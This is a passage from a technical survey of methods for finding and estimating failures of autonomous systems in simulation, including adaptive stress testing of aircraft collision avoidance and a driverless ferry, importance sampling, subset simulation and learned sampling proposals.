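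S-TaLiRo, a tool that searches the real simulator directly, found no failure of the two more serious kinds in the same time. But it could run at most three simulations in those four hours, so this result is weak evidence of how it would do with more time. Menghi and colleagues also did not compare ARIsTEO with random sampling on the satellite, and failures that turn up on the first pass may be common. On five smaller models, where they could repeat the experiment many times, ARIsTEO found violations far more often than S-TaLiRo on three and about equally often on the other two. Hobbs and colleagues advise doing most early work in simulations that take little compute, and this advice applies to searches too.

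### Failures too unlikely to matter

A plain robustness score does not account for how likely the disturbances are. Suppose the docking craft speeds only if its sensor reads 5 metres too far at all five steps. If each error has a 1 in 1,000 chance and the errors are independent, the chance of all five is 10⁻¹⁵, and redesigning the craft to survive them would waste money. But if one fault causes all five errors, the chance could be close to 1 in 1,000.

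The simplest precaution is to search only realistic values. Menghi and colleagues repeated their satellite search with narrower temperature ranges and still found violations, which makes those failures harder to dismiss. Engineers can also lower the score when disturbances are likely, which steers the search toward plausible failures. Adaptive stress testing, the subject of the next section, searches for the most likely failures.

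A failure that is hard to find may still be likely in use. In ten attempts of 1,500 runs each, random sampling found no violation of the car-speed requirement. By the 3/N rule, 15,000 runs without a violation imply that violations make up at most about 0.02% of the inputs being sampled. Yet a driver can cause one by holding the throttle fully open for 20 seconds. The sampler almost never picked several high throttle values in a row, but drivers keep the throttle high whenever they are in a hurry.

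### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no violation does not prove that a system is safe. In 2026, no tool found a violation of the condenser requirement in either input format, although FReaK had found violations in all ten of its attempts the year before.

The 3/N rule does not apply to a guided search, because it requires independent runs drawn from the disturbance model. In a guided search, each run depends on earlier ones, and the program chooses disturbances by their scores, regardless of their probability. Some tools estimate how much of the input space leads to failure, but these estimates can be badly wrong. Part-X, which divides the inputs into regions and models the score in each, found no violation of the five-car gap requirement and reported a 95% upper bound of zero on the share of inputs that fail. FReaK, using the same input format, found a violation of the same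 requirement in every attempt.

A search can also miss a violation by chance. For tests on models of a quadcopter, a kite, a bicycle and an F-16, *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) chose requirements that simulated annealing violated in 55% to 90% of searches. All of these requirements could therefore be violated, but 10% to 45% of searches didn't find a violation. At a 45% miss rate, three independent searches would all miss about 9% of the time. Engineers don't know the success rate for a new system, so they can't calculate how many failed searches would be enough.

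Corso and colleagues describe coverage measures, such as the largest gap between the disturbances already tried. These can show that a search has barely tested part of the input space, but a failure can still lie within a small gap.

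## Adaptive stress testing for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches a simulator for the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues point out that some failure is almost always possible, such as a collision with an oncoming car that swerves across the road at the last moment.

### The objective and the reward

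Let x_t be the disturbance at step t, s_t the state of the simulation at that step, and p(x_t | s_t) the probability of that disturbance in that state, according to the disturbance model. For a run of T steps, AST tries to

maximise p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(x_T | s_T), provided that the run ends in failure

It does this by reinforcement learning. A program called the agent chooses the disturbances, the simulator shows how the system under test responds, and the agent gradually learns which choices earn the most reward. The reward has three parts:

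- At each step, the agent receives log p(x_t | s_t).
- If the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed bonus R.
- If the run ends without a failure, it receives −d, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing.

The logarithm of a probability is zero for an event that is certain and more negative for less likely events, so each improbable disturbance lowers the agent's reward. Adding the logarithms gives the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. Because a larger product has a larger logarithm, the run with the highest sum also has the highest product. All failing runs get the same bonus, so once the agent has found a failure, it can improve its reward only by finding a more likely one.

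The miss distance guides the search until the agent finds a failure. Engineers who have no such measure can use a large fixed penalty instead, but the agent then gets the same penalty for a near miss as for an uneventful run, so the search takes longer. Because the bonus for finding a failure is also fixed, AST scores a gentle bump the same as a destructive crash unless engineers define failure more narrowly.

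### A three-step example

Suppose a drone starts 4 metres from a wall and tries to hover there for three seconds. Each second, the air is calm with probability 0.78, a gust pushes the drone 2 metres towards the wall with probability 0.20, or a strong gust pushes it 3 metres towards the wall with probability 0.02. If the drone has not hit the wall, its controller then moves it 1 metre away from the wall, but never past its starting position. The bonus for a collision is 10, and the miss distance is the closest the drone came to the wall, in metres.

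| Disturbances | Probability | Sum of logs | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, calm, calm | 0.47 | −0.7 | Misses by 4 m | −4.7 |
| Gust, calm, calm | 0.12 | −2.1 | Misses by 2 m | −4.1 |
| Gust, gust, calm | 0.031 | −3.5 | Misses by 1 m | −4.5 |
| Strong gust, strong gust | 0.0004 | −7.8 | Hits the wall | 2.2 |
| Gust, strong gust | 0.004 | −5.5 | Hits the wall | 4.5 |
| Gust, gust, gust | 0.008 | −4.8 | Hits the wall | 5.2 |

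Three ordinary gusts in a row are the most likely sequence that ends in a collision, so they get the highest reward. The drone crashes because its controller recovers too slowly between gusts. A falsification search would tend to pick two strong gusts, which push the drone hardest into the wall but are 20 times less likely.

The bonus must be large enough for the failure to outscore safe sequences. Without it, the three gusts would score −4.8, and the agent would choose a single gust followed by calm, which scores −4.1 but is not a failure.

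### Searching over random seeds

A computer could try every sequence in the drone example, but real disturbances usually vary continuously, and many simulators don't let outside programs read or set their internal state. Lee and colleagues faced this problem with an aircraft system that they received as a compiled program. They solved it by controlling the simulator's random numbers.

A simulator generates its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The agent can therefore choose a seed at each step, which the simulator turns into a disturbance. The agent returns to an earlier point in a run by restarting the simulator and replaying the same seeds up to that point. After each step, the simulator only has to return the probability of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance.

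Seeds have no useful order, since seed 18 may produce a completely different disturbance from seed 17. Adjusting a seed slightly is therefore pointless, and the agent has to remember which seeds led to good results. It does so with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play Go. Each branch of the tree is a seed, and each pass works like this:

1. The agent restarts the simulator from a fixed starting state.
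2. At each point already in the tree, it tries a new seed if it has tried fewer than kN^α seeds there. N is the number of earlier visits to that point, and k and α are settings. With k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, the limit is about 25 seeds after 100 visits.
3. Otherwise, it reuses the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward that followed that seed, n is how often the agent has used it, and c sets how much the agent explores.
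4. When it reaches a point that is not in the tree, it adds the point and completes the run with random seeds.
5. It updates Q for the seeds it chose in the tree, and saves the whole run if its reward is the highest so far.

The formula in step 3 keeps the agent from settling on one seed too early. Suppose that after 100 visits to some point, one seed has an average reward of −40 from 50 uses and another has −60 from 5 uses. With c = 100, the formula gives them values of about −10 and 36, so the agent tries the second seed again despite its worse average.

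The search returns a list of seeds, which engineers can replay to reproduce the failure exactly. This works only if all the randomness in the simulator comes from the seeds. A test rig with a real flight computer may not meet that condition, because its message timing can vary between runs. Such a rig would also be too slow for a search of thousands of runs.

### Near-collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. It warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or keep their current vertical path. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

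The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres. The simulated pilots always obeyed ACAS X's instructions, with a delay of five seconds for a first instruction and usually three for later ones. The simulated sensors had no noise.

For encounters between two aircraft, the team drew 100 starting situations from a statistical model of US radar data and simulated 2,000 runs from each. The search found a near-collision in 18 of the 100. For three aircraft, with 1,000 runs from each starting situation, it found a near-collision in 25 of 100. The three-aircraft situations were harder by design, because all three aircraft started on a circle and headed for its centre.

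The team also gave tree search and plain Monte Carlo simulation equal computing time on a laptop, again with 100 two-aircraft situations. Tree search found more near-collisions as the time limit increased, while Monte Carlo found none at any limit tested.

In one near-collision, ACAS X issued a climb instruction, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but the pilot's delay left too little time, and the near-collision occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. Most of the near-collisions also had several causes, such as a turn that brought the aircraft together sooner and a badly timed climb.

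The three-aircraft tests exposed a design flaw. ACAS X units exchange messages in pairs to decide which aircraft will climb and which will descend. With three aircraft, one may receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally it stays level, and the others pass above and below it. In several runs, however, all three received conflicting messages. Each got the same instruction, so they kept converging without gaining vertical separation.

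The developers already knew about this flaw, and the teams behind ACAS X and its predecessor were both working on it. But AST found it without being told where to look, which is good evidence that the method can find real design faults this way. Satellites or drones that settle their right of way in pairs could have a similar problem, and tests with only two vehicles would not reveal it.

### Differential stress testing

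Engineers often want to know whether a new system fails in situations that the old one could handle. Differential adaptive stress testing runs the new and old systems in parallel simulators with the same seeds. The agent receives the bonus if the new system fails and loses the same amount if the old one does. If neither fails, its reward is higher the closer the new system came to failure and the further the old one stayed from it. The reward also includes the log-probabilities from both simulators.

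The same seed produces the same disturbances only while the two systems behave alike. If an aircraft has received an instruction in one simulator but not in the other, the two simulated pilots are in different situations, and the simulators may draw different manoeuvres for them.

Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. They searched 2,700 two-aircraft situations in each direction and kept the ten highest-scoring runs from each situation, or 27,000 in all.

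| Search | Near-collisions in 27,000 returned runs | Starting situations they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

It is better to compare starting situations than individual runs, because runs from the same situation are often nearly identical. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would happen by chance about 5% of the time. This is modest evidence in favour of ACAS X. Large random simulations at MIT Lincoln Laboratory provide much stronger evidence. In them, ACAS X had between 17% and 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS, depending on the set of encounters.

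The individual runs are more useful than the totals because they show what each system does badly. ACAS X warns pilots later, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one run, two aircraft approached each other at vertical speeds above 70 feet per second and could not level off in time. TCAS had trouble with reversing its instructions. In one failure, it gave its first instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, then reversed them, and the pilots' delayed responses led to two more crossings and a near-collision.

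Lee and colleagues also suggest using the method to check software updates. A spacecraft team could use it to look for situations in which a patched controller fails but the version already in flight does not.

### Ferries, drones and spacecraft

Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, applied AST to an earlier version of the navigation software for milliAmpere 2, a small driverless ferry. The ferry carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim, Norway, during a three-week trial in 2022. It follows a fixed route and avoids other vessels only by changing speed. In the tests, the agent controlled the speed and heading of the other vessels and added noise to the ferry's estimates of their positions.

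At first, most of the failures were collisions in which another vessel hit the stationary ferry. The team did not consider these faults in the ferry's software, so it redefined a failure as a collision in which the ferry was moving. This made the results more useful but also excluded any case in which the ferry stopped in the path of a vessel that could not avoid it.

In one of the remaining failures, a vessel that had been heading west turned sharply south, towards the ferry, seven seconds before the collision. The ferry kept an almost constant speed. Its software updated its information about other vessels only every four seconds, so it had at most two updates to react to.

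Vatle and colleagues also compared two ways of connecting AST to the simulator. One agent could see the vessels' positions and choose disturbances directly, while the other could only choose seeds. In 50,000 runs each, the first found 4,493 failures and the second 4,035. This small difference suggests that engineers lose little by using seeds, though the comparison covers only one scenario. Seeds are also much easier to set up when the simulator is complicated or belongs to someone else.

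Vatle and colleagues say the results increase confidence in the ferry's behaviour. The failures hardly support that, although they do show the developers where to look. The researchers admit that some of the other vessels behaved irrationally. They also note that because the search counted only collisions as failures, it could not have found a deadlock, in which the ferry stops for a stationary object and never moves again.

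NASA researchers used AST on ACAS sXu, a version of the aircraft collision avoidance system for small drones. They trained a neural network to choose the disturbances, and according to Vatle and colleagues, the failures they found helped refine the system. For machines that steer by camera, the disturbances can be changes to the image. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) searched for the most likely sequence of image changes that would make a taxiing aircraft fail. The failures they found were more likely than those found by the baseline methods.

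Researchers have also applied AST to spacecraft. The Aerospace Corporation's *AEROSPACE SESSIONS AT 2026 ASCEND* (2026) lists a 20 May 2026 talk by Behrendt, Mangel and Hobbs on combinatorial and adaptive stress testing of neural network controllers with runtime assurance, a safety monitor that can override the controllers. Hobbs and colleagues cite this work for the stress tests of the neural network that later steered a CubeSat in orbit, but they do not report the number or kind of failures that AST found.

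Those tests used a simple physics model, and the team found two further problems only when it ran the network on the flight computer. AST can search only the behaviour that a simulator reproduces, so with such a model it cannot find problems that come from the flight computer or its messages.

### Find rates and failure probabilities

AST found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 two-aircraft situations, but this is not the rate at which ACAS X fails. MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated nearly six million random encounters with a later version of ACAS X and put the probability of a near-collision at 1.7 in 10,000. The AST figure is about a thousand times higher because it counts every situation in which the agent caused a near-collision, even through a very unlikely series of manoeuvres. It also depends on how long the agent searches. In the other 82 situations, a near-collision may have been impossible,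 or the agent may not have found one.

The probability attached to each failure can be just as misleading in the other direction. One of the two-aircraft near-collisions had a value of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which looks negligible. But for continuous disturbances this value is a probability density, which becomes tiny over any long run. If a disturbance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, even its most likely value, zero, has a density of only 0.4, and forty zeros in a row have a density of about 10⁻¹⁶. The density also depends on the units, since measuring a disturbance in centimetres instead of metres divides it by 100 at every step.

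Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, call these values meaningless in both absolute and relative terms, and warn that people may take them as proof of very low risk. Their claim about relative terms is a little too strong. If two runs have the same length and the same kinds of disturbance, the ratio of their densities shows which run, taken together with its very close variants, is more likely. But it does not show which kind of failure is more common, because one kind may have far more variants than another.

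The proposed remedy is to use a failure found by AST as the starting point for importance sampling, which can estimate the total probability of all similar failures.

### Settling on one kind of failure

The most likely failure may account for only a small part of the risk. In the drone example, nine sequences end in a collision, with a total probability of 2.4%. The most likely one, three ordinary gusts, contributes 0.8%. The other eight all include a strong gust and together contribute 1.6%. Fixing only the most likely failure would therefore leave two-thirds of the risk.

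Keeping more of the best runs does not solve this because, as Lipkis and Agogino explain, with enough training the top results all become slight variations of the same failure. Lee and colleagues got more variety by starting from many different situations, but each search starts without using anything learned in the others. Lipkis and Agogino instead train one agent on many starting states, so that it learns which disturbance is most dangerous in each. This requires a simulator that reveals its state, so it gives up the main advantage of using seeds.

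Testers can also use part of the test budget for runs that don't target the most likely failure. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly over the possible inputs when nobody knows where a trained controller will fail. Its own method starts with the tasks that look hardest, then uses the locations of any failures to guide further tests while still covering the rest of the input range.

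Some robot failures depend less on the order of events than on conditions that stay fixed throughout a run, such as the weight of an object that an arm has to lift. *ROBOGATE* (2026) draws this contrast with AST and tests robot controllers before deployment by varying the fixed conditions instead. It takes extra samples near the boundary between success and failure and can vary eight or more conditions at once. Using both methods makes sense for a robot arm, because a heavy object may be dangerous only if the arm also slips at the wrong moment.

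### Errors in the disturbance model

AST ranks failures using probabilities that engineers supply, so a moderate error in those probabilities can change which failure ranks as most likely. In the drone example, the most likely failure is three ordinary gusts as long as the probability of a strong gust is below 4%. If engineers assume 2% but the true figure is 5%, the most likely failure is actually an ordinary gust and a strong one, and the designers should worry about a different weakness.

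Dependence between steps matters even more. The example treats each second's wind as independent, but real gusts often last for several seconds. If a gust in one second raises the chance of a gust in the next from 20% to 60%, the probability of three gusty seconds in a row rises from 0.8% to 7.2%. AST can account for this if the simulation state includes whether the wind was already gusting. If engineers leave that out, the agent is penalized for each second of a gust as if it were a new one, and long disturbances look much rarer than they are.

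The model can also make failures look too likely. Some of the simulated near-collisions with ACAS X happened because one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another just before they passed. Lee and colleagues believe that this is rarer in reality than in their model, because the simulator left out the earlier warnings that pilots receive about nearby traffic. ACAS X could guard against such manoeuvres by intervening sooner, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts on ordinary flights. A designer who trusted the model's probabilities could easily accept more of these alerts than the real risk justifies.

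Engineers can reduce these errors by reviewing the failures by hand, as both the aircraft and ferry teams did. This review can remove unrealistic failures, but it misses realistic ones that the disturbance model ranked too low for the search to return. Engineers can also repeat the search with different disturbance models. Failures that stay near the top under all of them deserve attention first.

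This is a particular problem for spacecraft going somewhere new. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) describes how the OSIRIS-REx mission found the asteroid Bennu much rockier than expected. The team judged the planned laser navigation too risky for touchdown and switched to an experimental camera-based system. A disturbance model written before arrival would probably have treated such rough ground as very unlikely, so AST would have favoured failures on smoother terrain. For an unvisited world, engineers can give a wide range of conditions equal probability, so that the search does not dismiss any of them in advance. The search then produces a list of conditions the spacecraft can't handle, but the order of the list is little guide to which ones it will meet.

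## Estimating the probability of failure

Adaptive stress testing finds the most likely failure, but the decision to fly a system depends on the combined probability of all its failures. Plain Monte Carlo simulation can measure that probability, but it needs 10 million runs for a failure that happens once in 100,000. Other methods can get a similar answer from a few hundred or a few thousand runs by concentrating on dangerous conditions. If a team overlooks one way the system can fail, these methods can produce an estimate that looks precise but is far too low.

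### Importance sampling

If a lander's altimeter freezes in 1 run out of 1,000, engineers could make it freeze in half of the simulated runs, which is 500 times as often, and count each resulting failure as 1/500 of a failure. If 50 out of 1,000 such runs fail, all with a frozen altimeter, the estimated failure probability is 50 × (1/500) / 1,000, or 10⁻⁴.

Importance sampling applies the same correction to any disturbance. As before, p(x) is the disturbance model. Let q(x), called the proposal, be the distribution from which engineers actually draw. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

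P_fail = ∫ 1{x fails} p(x) dx = ∫ 1{x fails} [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The last expression is an average over draws from q. Engineers therefore draw N disturbances from q, simulate each one, and calculate

estimate = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) × 1{xᵢ fails}, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The weight w is less than 1 for disturbances that q produces too often and more than 1 for those it produces too rarely. The estimate is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every disturbance that could cause a failure.

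A perfect proposal would produce only failures, each in proportion to its real likelihood. Every weight would then equal P_fail, so a single run would give the exact answer. Constructing this proposal requires already knowing P_fail, but most of the methods in this section are attempts to approximate it.

### 510 runs instead of 29 million

Suppose the only disturbance a craft faces is a gust, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The craft fails if the gust exceeds 4.5, which has a probability of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 29 million runs to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10%.

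Now draw the gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4.5 instead. Half of the runs fail, and the weight is

w(x) = e^(10.125 − 4.5x)

A failure at 4.5 counts as 0.00004 of a failure, and one at 5.5 counts as about a hundredth of that. The number of runs needed depends on how much the weighted results vary. If Φ̄(9) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 9, the variance of a single run, relative to the square of the true probability, is

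e^(20.25) × Φ̄(9) / P_fail² − 1 ≈ 5.1

The relative error after N runs is √(5.1/N), so reaching a 10% error takes about 510 runs. Plain Monte Carlo needs 58,000 times as many runs for the same error.

### What a bad proposal does

Suppose the same craft also fails when a gust from the opposite direction goes below −4. This failure is more likely than the one above 4.5, and it raises the true probability of failure to 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. An engineer who doesn't know about it and still centres q on 4.5 will get an estimate of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, give or take 10%, which is a tenth of the true value.

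The estimate is still formally right on average, because about one draw in 10¹⁷ falls below −4 and has a weight of over a trillion. In practice nobody will ever see such a draw, so repeating the whole exercise would give nearly the same wrong answer. The 10% error margin does not reveal this error, because engineers calculate it from the failures they found.

A proposal can also be bad because it changes too much. Suppose there are ten more disturbances that have no effect on this failure, such as noise in an unused sensor, and q shifts each of them by half a standard deviation. Each needless shift multiplies the mean square of the weights by about 1.28, and the number of runs needed rises from 510 to about 7,300. With 100 needless shifts, it rises to 44 trillion, far more than plain Monte Carlo would take. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent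 Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) explains that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of disturbance values. A simulated flight with six noisy measurements at each of 200 time steps has 1,200 disturbance values.

### The cross-entropy method

Nobody knows in advance where to centre q for a real robot. The cross-entropy method finds out in rounds:

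1. Draw disturbances from the current q, which at first is the disturbance model itself, and simulate them.
2. Keep the tenth of the runs that came closest to failing.
3. Fit a new q, usually a normal distribution, to the disturbances in those runs, counting each one by its weight p(x)/q(x).
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the runs fail, fit q once more to the failures, and use it for importance sampling.

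In the example where failures occur only above 4.5, the most dangerous tenth of the first round consists of gusts above 1.28, which average 1.8. If the standard deviation stays at 1, the centre of q moves from 0 to 1.8, then 3.3, then 4.7. Each of the three rounds uses 1,000 runs, so the search takes 3,000 runs before the final 500 or so.

The cross-entropy method has trouble when a system can fail in several ways, because its proposal distribution is a single normal distribution with only one peak. Delecki and colleagues tested it on a simulated upright pendulum that random torques could push over to the left or the right. Ten million plain Monte Carlo runs gave a failure probability of 1.96 × 10⁻⁵. Ten cross-entropy estimates, each using 50,000 runs, were 54% too low on average and varied by only about 5 percentage points, because the proposal distribution pushed the pendulum in only one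 direction.

Plain Monte Carlo did worse by most measures, since 50,000 runs contain only one failure on average. But engineers could at least tell that its ten estimates were unreliable, because they varied widely. The cross-entropy estimates were all wrong despite being close to each other, so consistent results from repeated runs of one method are poor evidence that it has found every kind of failure.

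### Subset simulation

Subset simulation needs no proposal. It breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities:

10⁻⁶ = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1

Each factor is the chance that a run reaches the next level of danger, given that it has reached the one before. With 1,000 runs per level, the procedure is:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs from the disturbance model and keep the 100 that came closest to failing. The least dangerous of these sets the first level.
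2. Make small random changes to the disturbances in each kept run and simulate it again. Reject any change that takes the run back below the level, and reject some of those that make the disturbances less likely, so that the runs still follow the disturbance model.
3. Continue until there are 1,000 runs above the level. Keep the most dangerous 100, set the next level and repeat.
4. When at least a tenth of the runs are failures, multiply 0.1 for each completed level by the share of runs that fail at the last one.

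For the gust example, the levels would be about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26. About 34% of gusts above 4.26 also exceed 4.5, so the probability of a gust above 4.5 is about 0.1⁵ × 0.34 = 3.4 × 10⁻⁶.

Six levels of 1,000 runs take 5,500 simulations, since each level after the first reuses 100 runs. If the runs were independent, the relative error would be about 23%, and reducing it to 10% would take roughly 30,000 simulations instead of 100 million. The actual number needed is higher because runs made by slightly changing earlier ones resemble each other.

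The approach assumes that near misses lead to failures, which may not hold for complicated controllers. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight openly available car autopilots and found that most behaved inconsistently. An autopilot could handle a difficult situation and then fail in an easier one. If a controller fails in conditions that look safe, keeping only the most dangerous-looking tenth of the runs may discard the ones that lead to that failure.

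### Neural bridge sampling

Each level in subset simulation is a hard cut-off, so a run that falls just short counts for nothing. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), replaced the cut-offs with a penalty that gradually becomes stricter. If m(x) is the distance by which a run misses failure, the distribution at stage k is proportional to

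p(x) × e^(−βₖ m(x))

At the first stage β is 0, which gives the ordinary disturbance model. As β grows, safe runs lose weight, while failures, for which m is 0, keep their full weight. A run with an m of 2 keeps 14% of its original weight when β is 1 and 0.2% when β is 3.

At each stage the algorithm copies promising runs and drops others. It then adjusts the disturbances in the remaining runs using the gradient of the miss distance, the direction in which a small change brings a run closest to failure. To calculate the probability of failure, it estimates the ratio of each stage's total weight to the previous stage's, then multiplies these ratios together and by the share of final runs that fail. For example, four ratios of 0.1 and a final share of 30% would give a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵.

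The ratios are accurate only if neighbouring distributions overlap, so the algorithm compares both neighbours with a "bridge" distribution halfway between them. It also trains a neural network to reshape each distribution into something close to a standard normal, which increases the overlap.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on two designs for a rocket that had to land on a pad 15 metres in radius, with 100 numbers describing the sequence of wind gusts it met. They also tested it on a neural network that drives a simulated car up a hill, with two numbers describing the car's starting position and speed. Each estimate used 50,000 to 100,000 runs, and the team calculated the reference values from 50 million plain runs. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error over ten trials. Multilevel splitting, which has its own column, is closely related to subset simulation.

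| System | Reference probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rocket | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Second rocket | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Hill-climbing car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |

The engineers' limit in this exercise was a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. Neural bridge sampling showed clearly that the first rocket exceeded this limit, while plain Monte Carlo could not with the same number of runs. On the hill-climbing car, whose failures occupy a thin, irregular region, multilevel splitting was less accurate than plain Monte Carlo.

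The main practical obstacle is the need for a gradient, which many simulators can't supply. The team had to fit an approximate model to get one for two programs that steer a racing car from images. The errors were 35% and 48%, compared with about 100% for plain Monte Carlo.

### A surrogate for the simulator

When each simulation is slow, engineers can run most of their tests on a fast approximation, or surrogate model, as ARIsTEO did in its satellite search. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model common in Bayesian optimisation, as its surrogate to predict the chance of failure at untried inputs. The method needs only a pass or fail result from each run, so it suits systems with no useful measure of how close a run came to failing.

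In every round, the method chooses three new inputs to simulate:

- one where the surrogate is most uncertain, to look for unknown failures
- one on the predicted border between passing and failing, to locate it more exactly
- one drawn from the predicted failures according to how likely they are in operation

All three parts of the method matter. On a test problem with two separate failure regions and a budget of 90 runs, the full method had an error of 3.6%. Refining the border alone gave an error of 94%, because the runs tended to go to only one of the failure regions.

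Moss and colleagues then tested a neural network that finds runways in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A flight simulator generated the images from two inputs, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. The test counted a failure when the network failed to detect the runway in an image. After 999 runs, the team calculated the failure probability from the surrogate's predictions on a grid of 500 × 500 inputs, weighting each point by its likelihood. The estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³ and had changed little after about 400 runs.

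Of the 999 simulated images, 571 were failures, where plain sampling would have produced about six. The error of the runway detector estimate is unknown because the team had no reference value, but on three artificial problems with known answers, the method was within 1% after 999 runs. It would be worthwhile to check the runway estimate with plain Monte Carlo, which would need about 17,000 images for an error of 10% at a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³.

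The grid is practical only because there are two inputs. A grid with 500 values for each of ten inputs would have about 10²⁷ points. The final calculation also uses the surrogate in place of the simulator, so the estimate omits any failure region that the surrogate doesn't predict. Engineers can avoid this by using the surrogate only to choose q and then running the simulator, a common practice according to *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026). An inaccurate surrogate then requires extra runs, but it biases the estimate only if sampling from q can't produce some of the failures.

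### Disturbances that respond to the system

A long mission has too many disturbance values for a single proposal to choose them all at once. An alternative is to choose each disturbance during the run, based on the system's current state. Feng and colleagues took this approach in a 2023 *Nature* study. They trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for a self-driving car, then weighted the results to correct for this. Because most moments in traffic are uneventful, they used "dense" reinforcement learning, which learns only from the moments that affect safety. They reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also used the simulated traffic around a real car on test tracks.

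Training such a policy with reinforcement learning often takes a great deal of data or many simulations, as Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) note in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*. Later researchers looked for ways to learn from fewer runs and to cover more kinds of failure.

Delecki and colleagues trained a neural network that takes the current state s and returns a normal distribution for the next disturbance. The weight of a whole run is then the product of the weights at each step:

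w = [p(x₁ | s₁)/q(x₁ | s₁)] × [p(x₂ | s₂)/q(x₂ | s₂)] × … × [p(x_T | s_T)/q(x_T | s_T)]

The network generates a run's disturbances in steps rather than all at once. For the F-16 test problem, it generates 6 numbers at a time instead of 1,200. During training, the algorithm keeps a collection of runs, uses the network to generate a possible replacement for each, and tends to accept replacements that are closer to the true distribution of failures. It then adjusts the network to make the accepted runs more probable. Near misses count as partial failures, so the network can learn before real failures appear.

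This table shows the average size of the error in ten trials of 50,000 runs, measured against 10 million plain Monte Carlo runs:

| System | Disturbance values per run | Reference probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 500 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
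| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 1,200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum result shows why the state matters. The network learned to push the pendulum in whichever direction it was leaning, so one rule covers both ways of falling. In the F-16 simulation, the network increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft began to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

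The smallest errors in the table are about as small as the experiment could measure. Ten million runs of the pendulum produced only about 196 failures, so the reference value is uncertain by about 7%. Learned proposals are not always reliable, since an older method in the same comparison, which learned its proposal by a different form of reinforcement learning, underestimated the failure probability by 91% on both aircraft problems.

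### Sampling many kinds of failure

The network that Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer used can react to each state, but it still returns a normal distribution, which has only one peak. Diffusion models, neural networks best known for generating images, are more flexible. They start with random noise and remove it step by step until something realistic is left. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model to generate sequences of disturbances that make a system fail.

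Training begins with ordinary disturbance sequences from the disturbance model, each labelled with the robustness of the run it caused. The diffusion model learns to generate a sequence for any requested robustness. The algorithm then uses it to generate sequences that should be closer to failure, simulates them to measure their actual robustness, and retrains the diffusion model on the most dangerous ones. It repeats this until a set share of the new runs fail, usually half.

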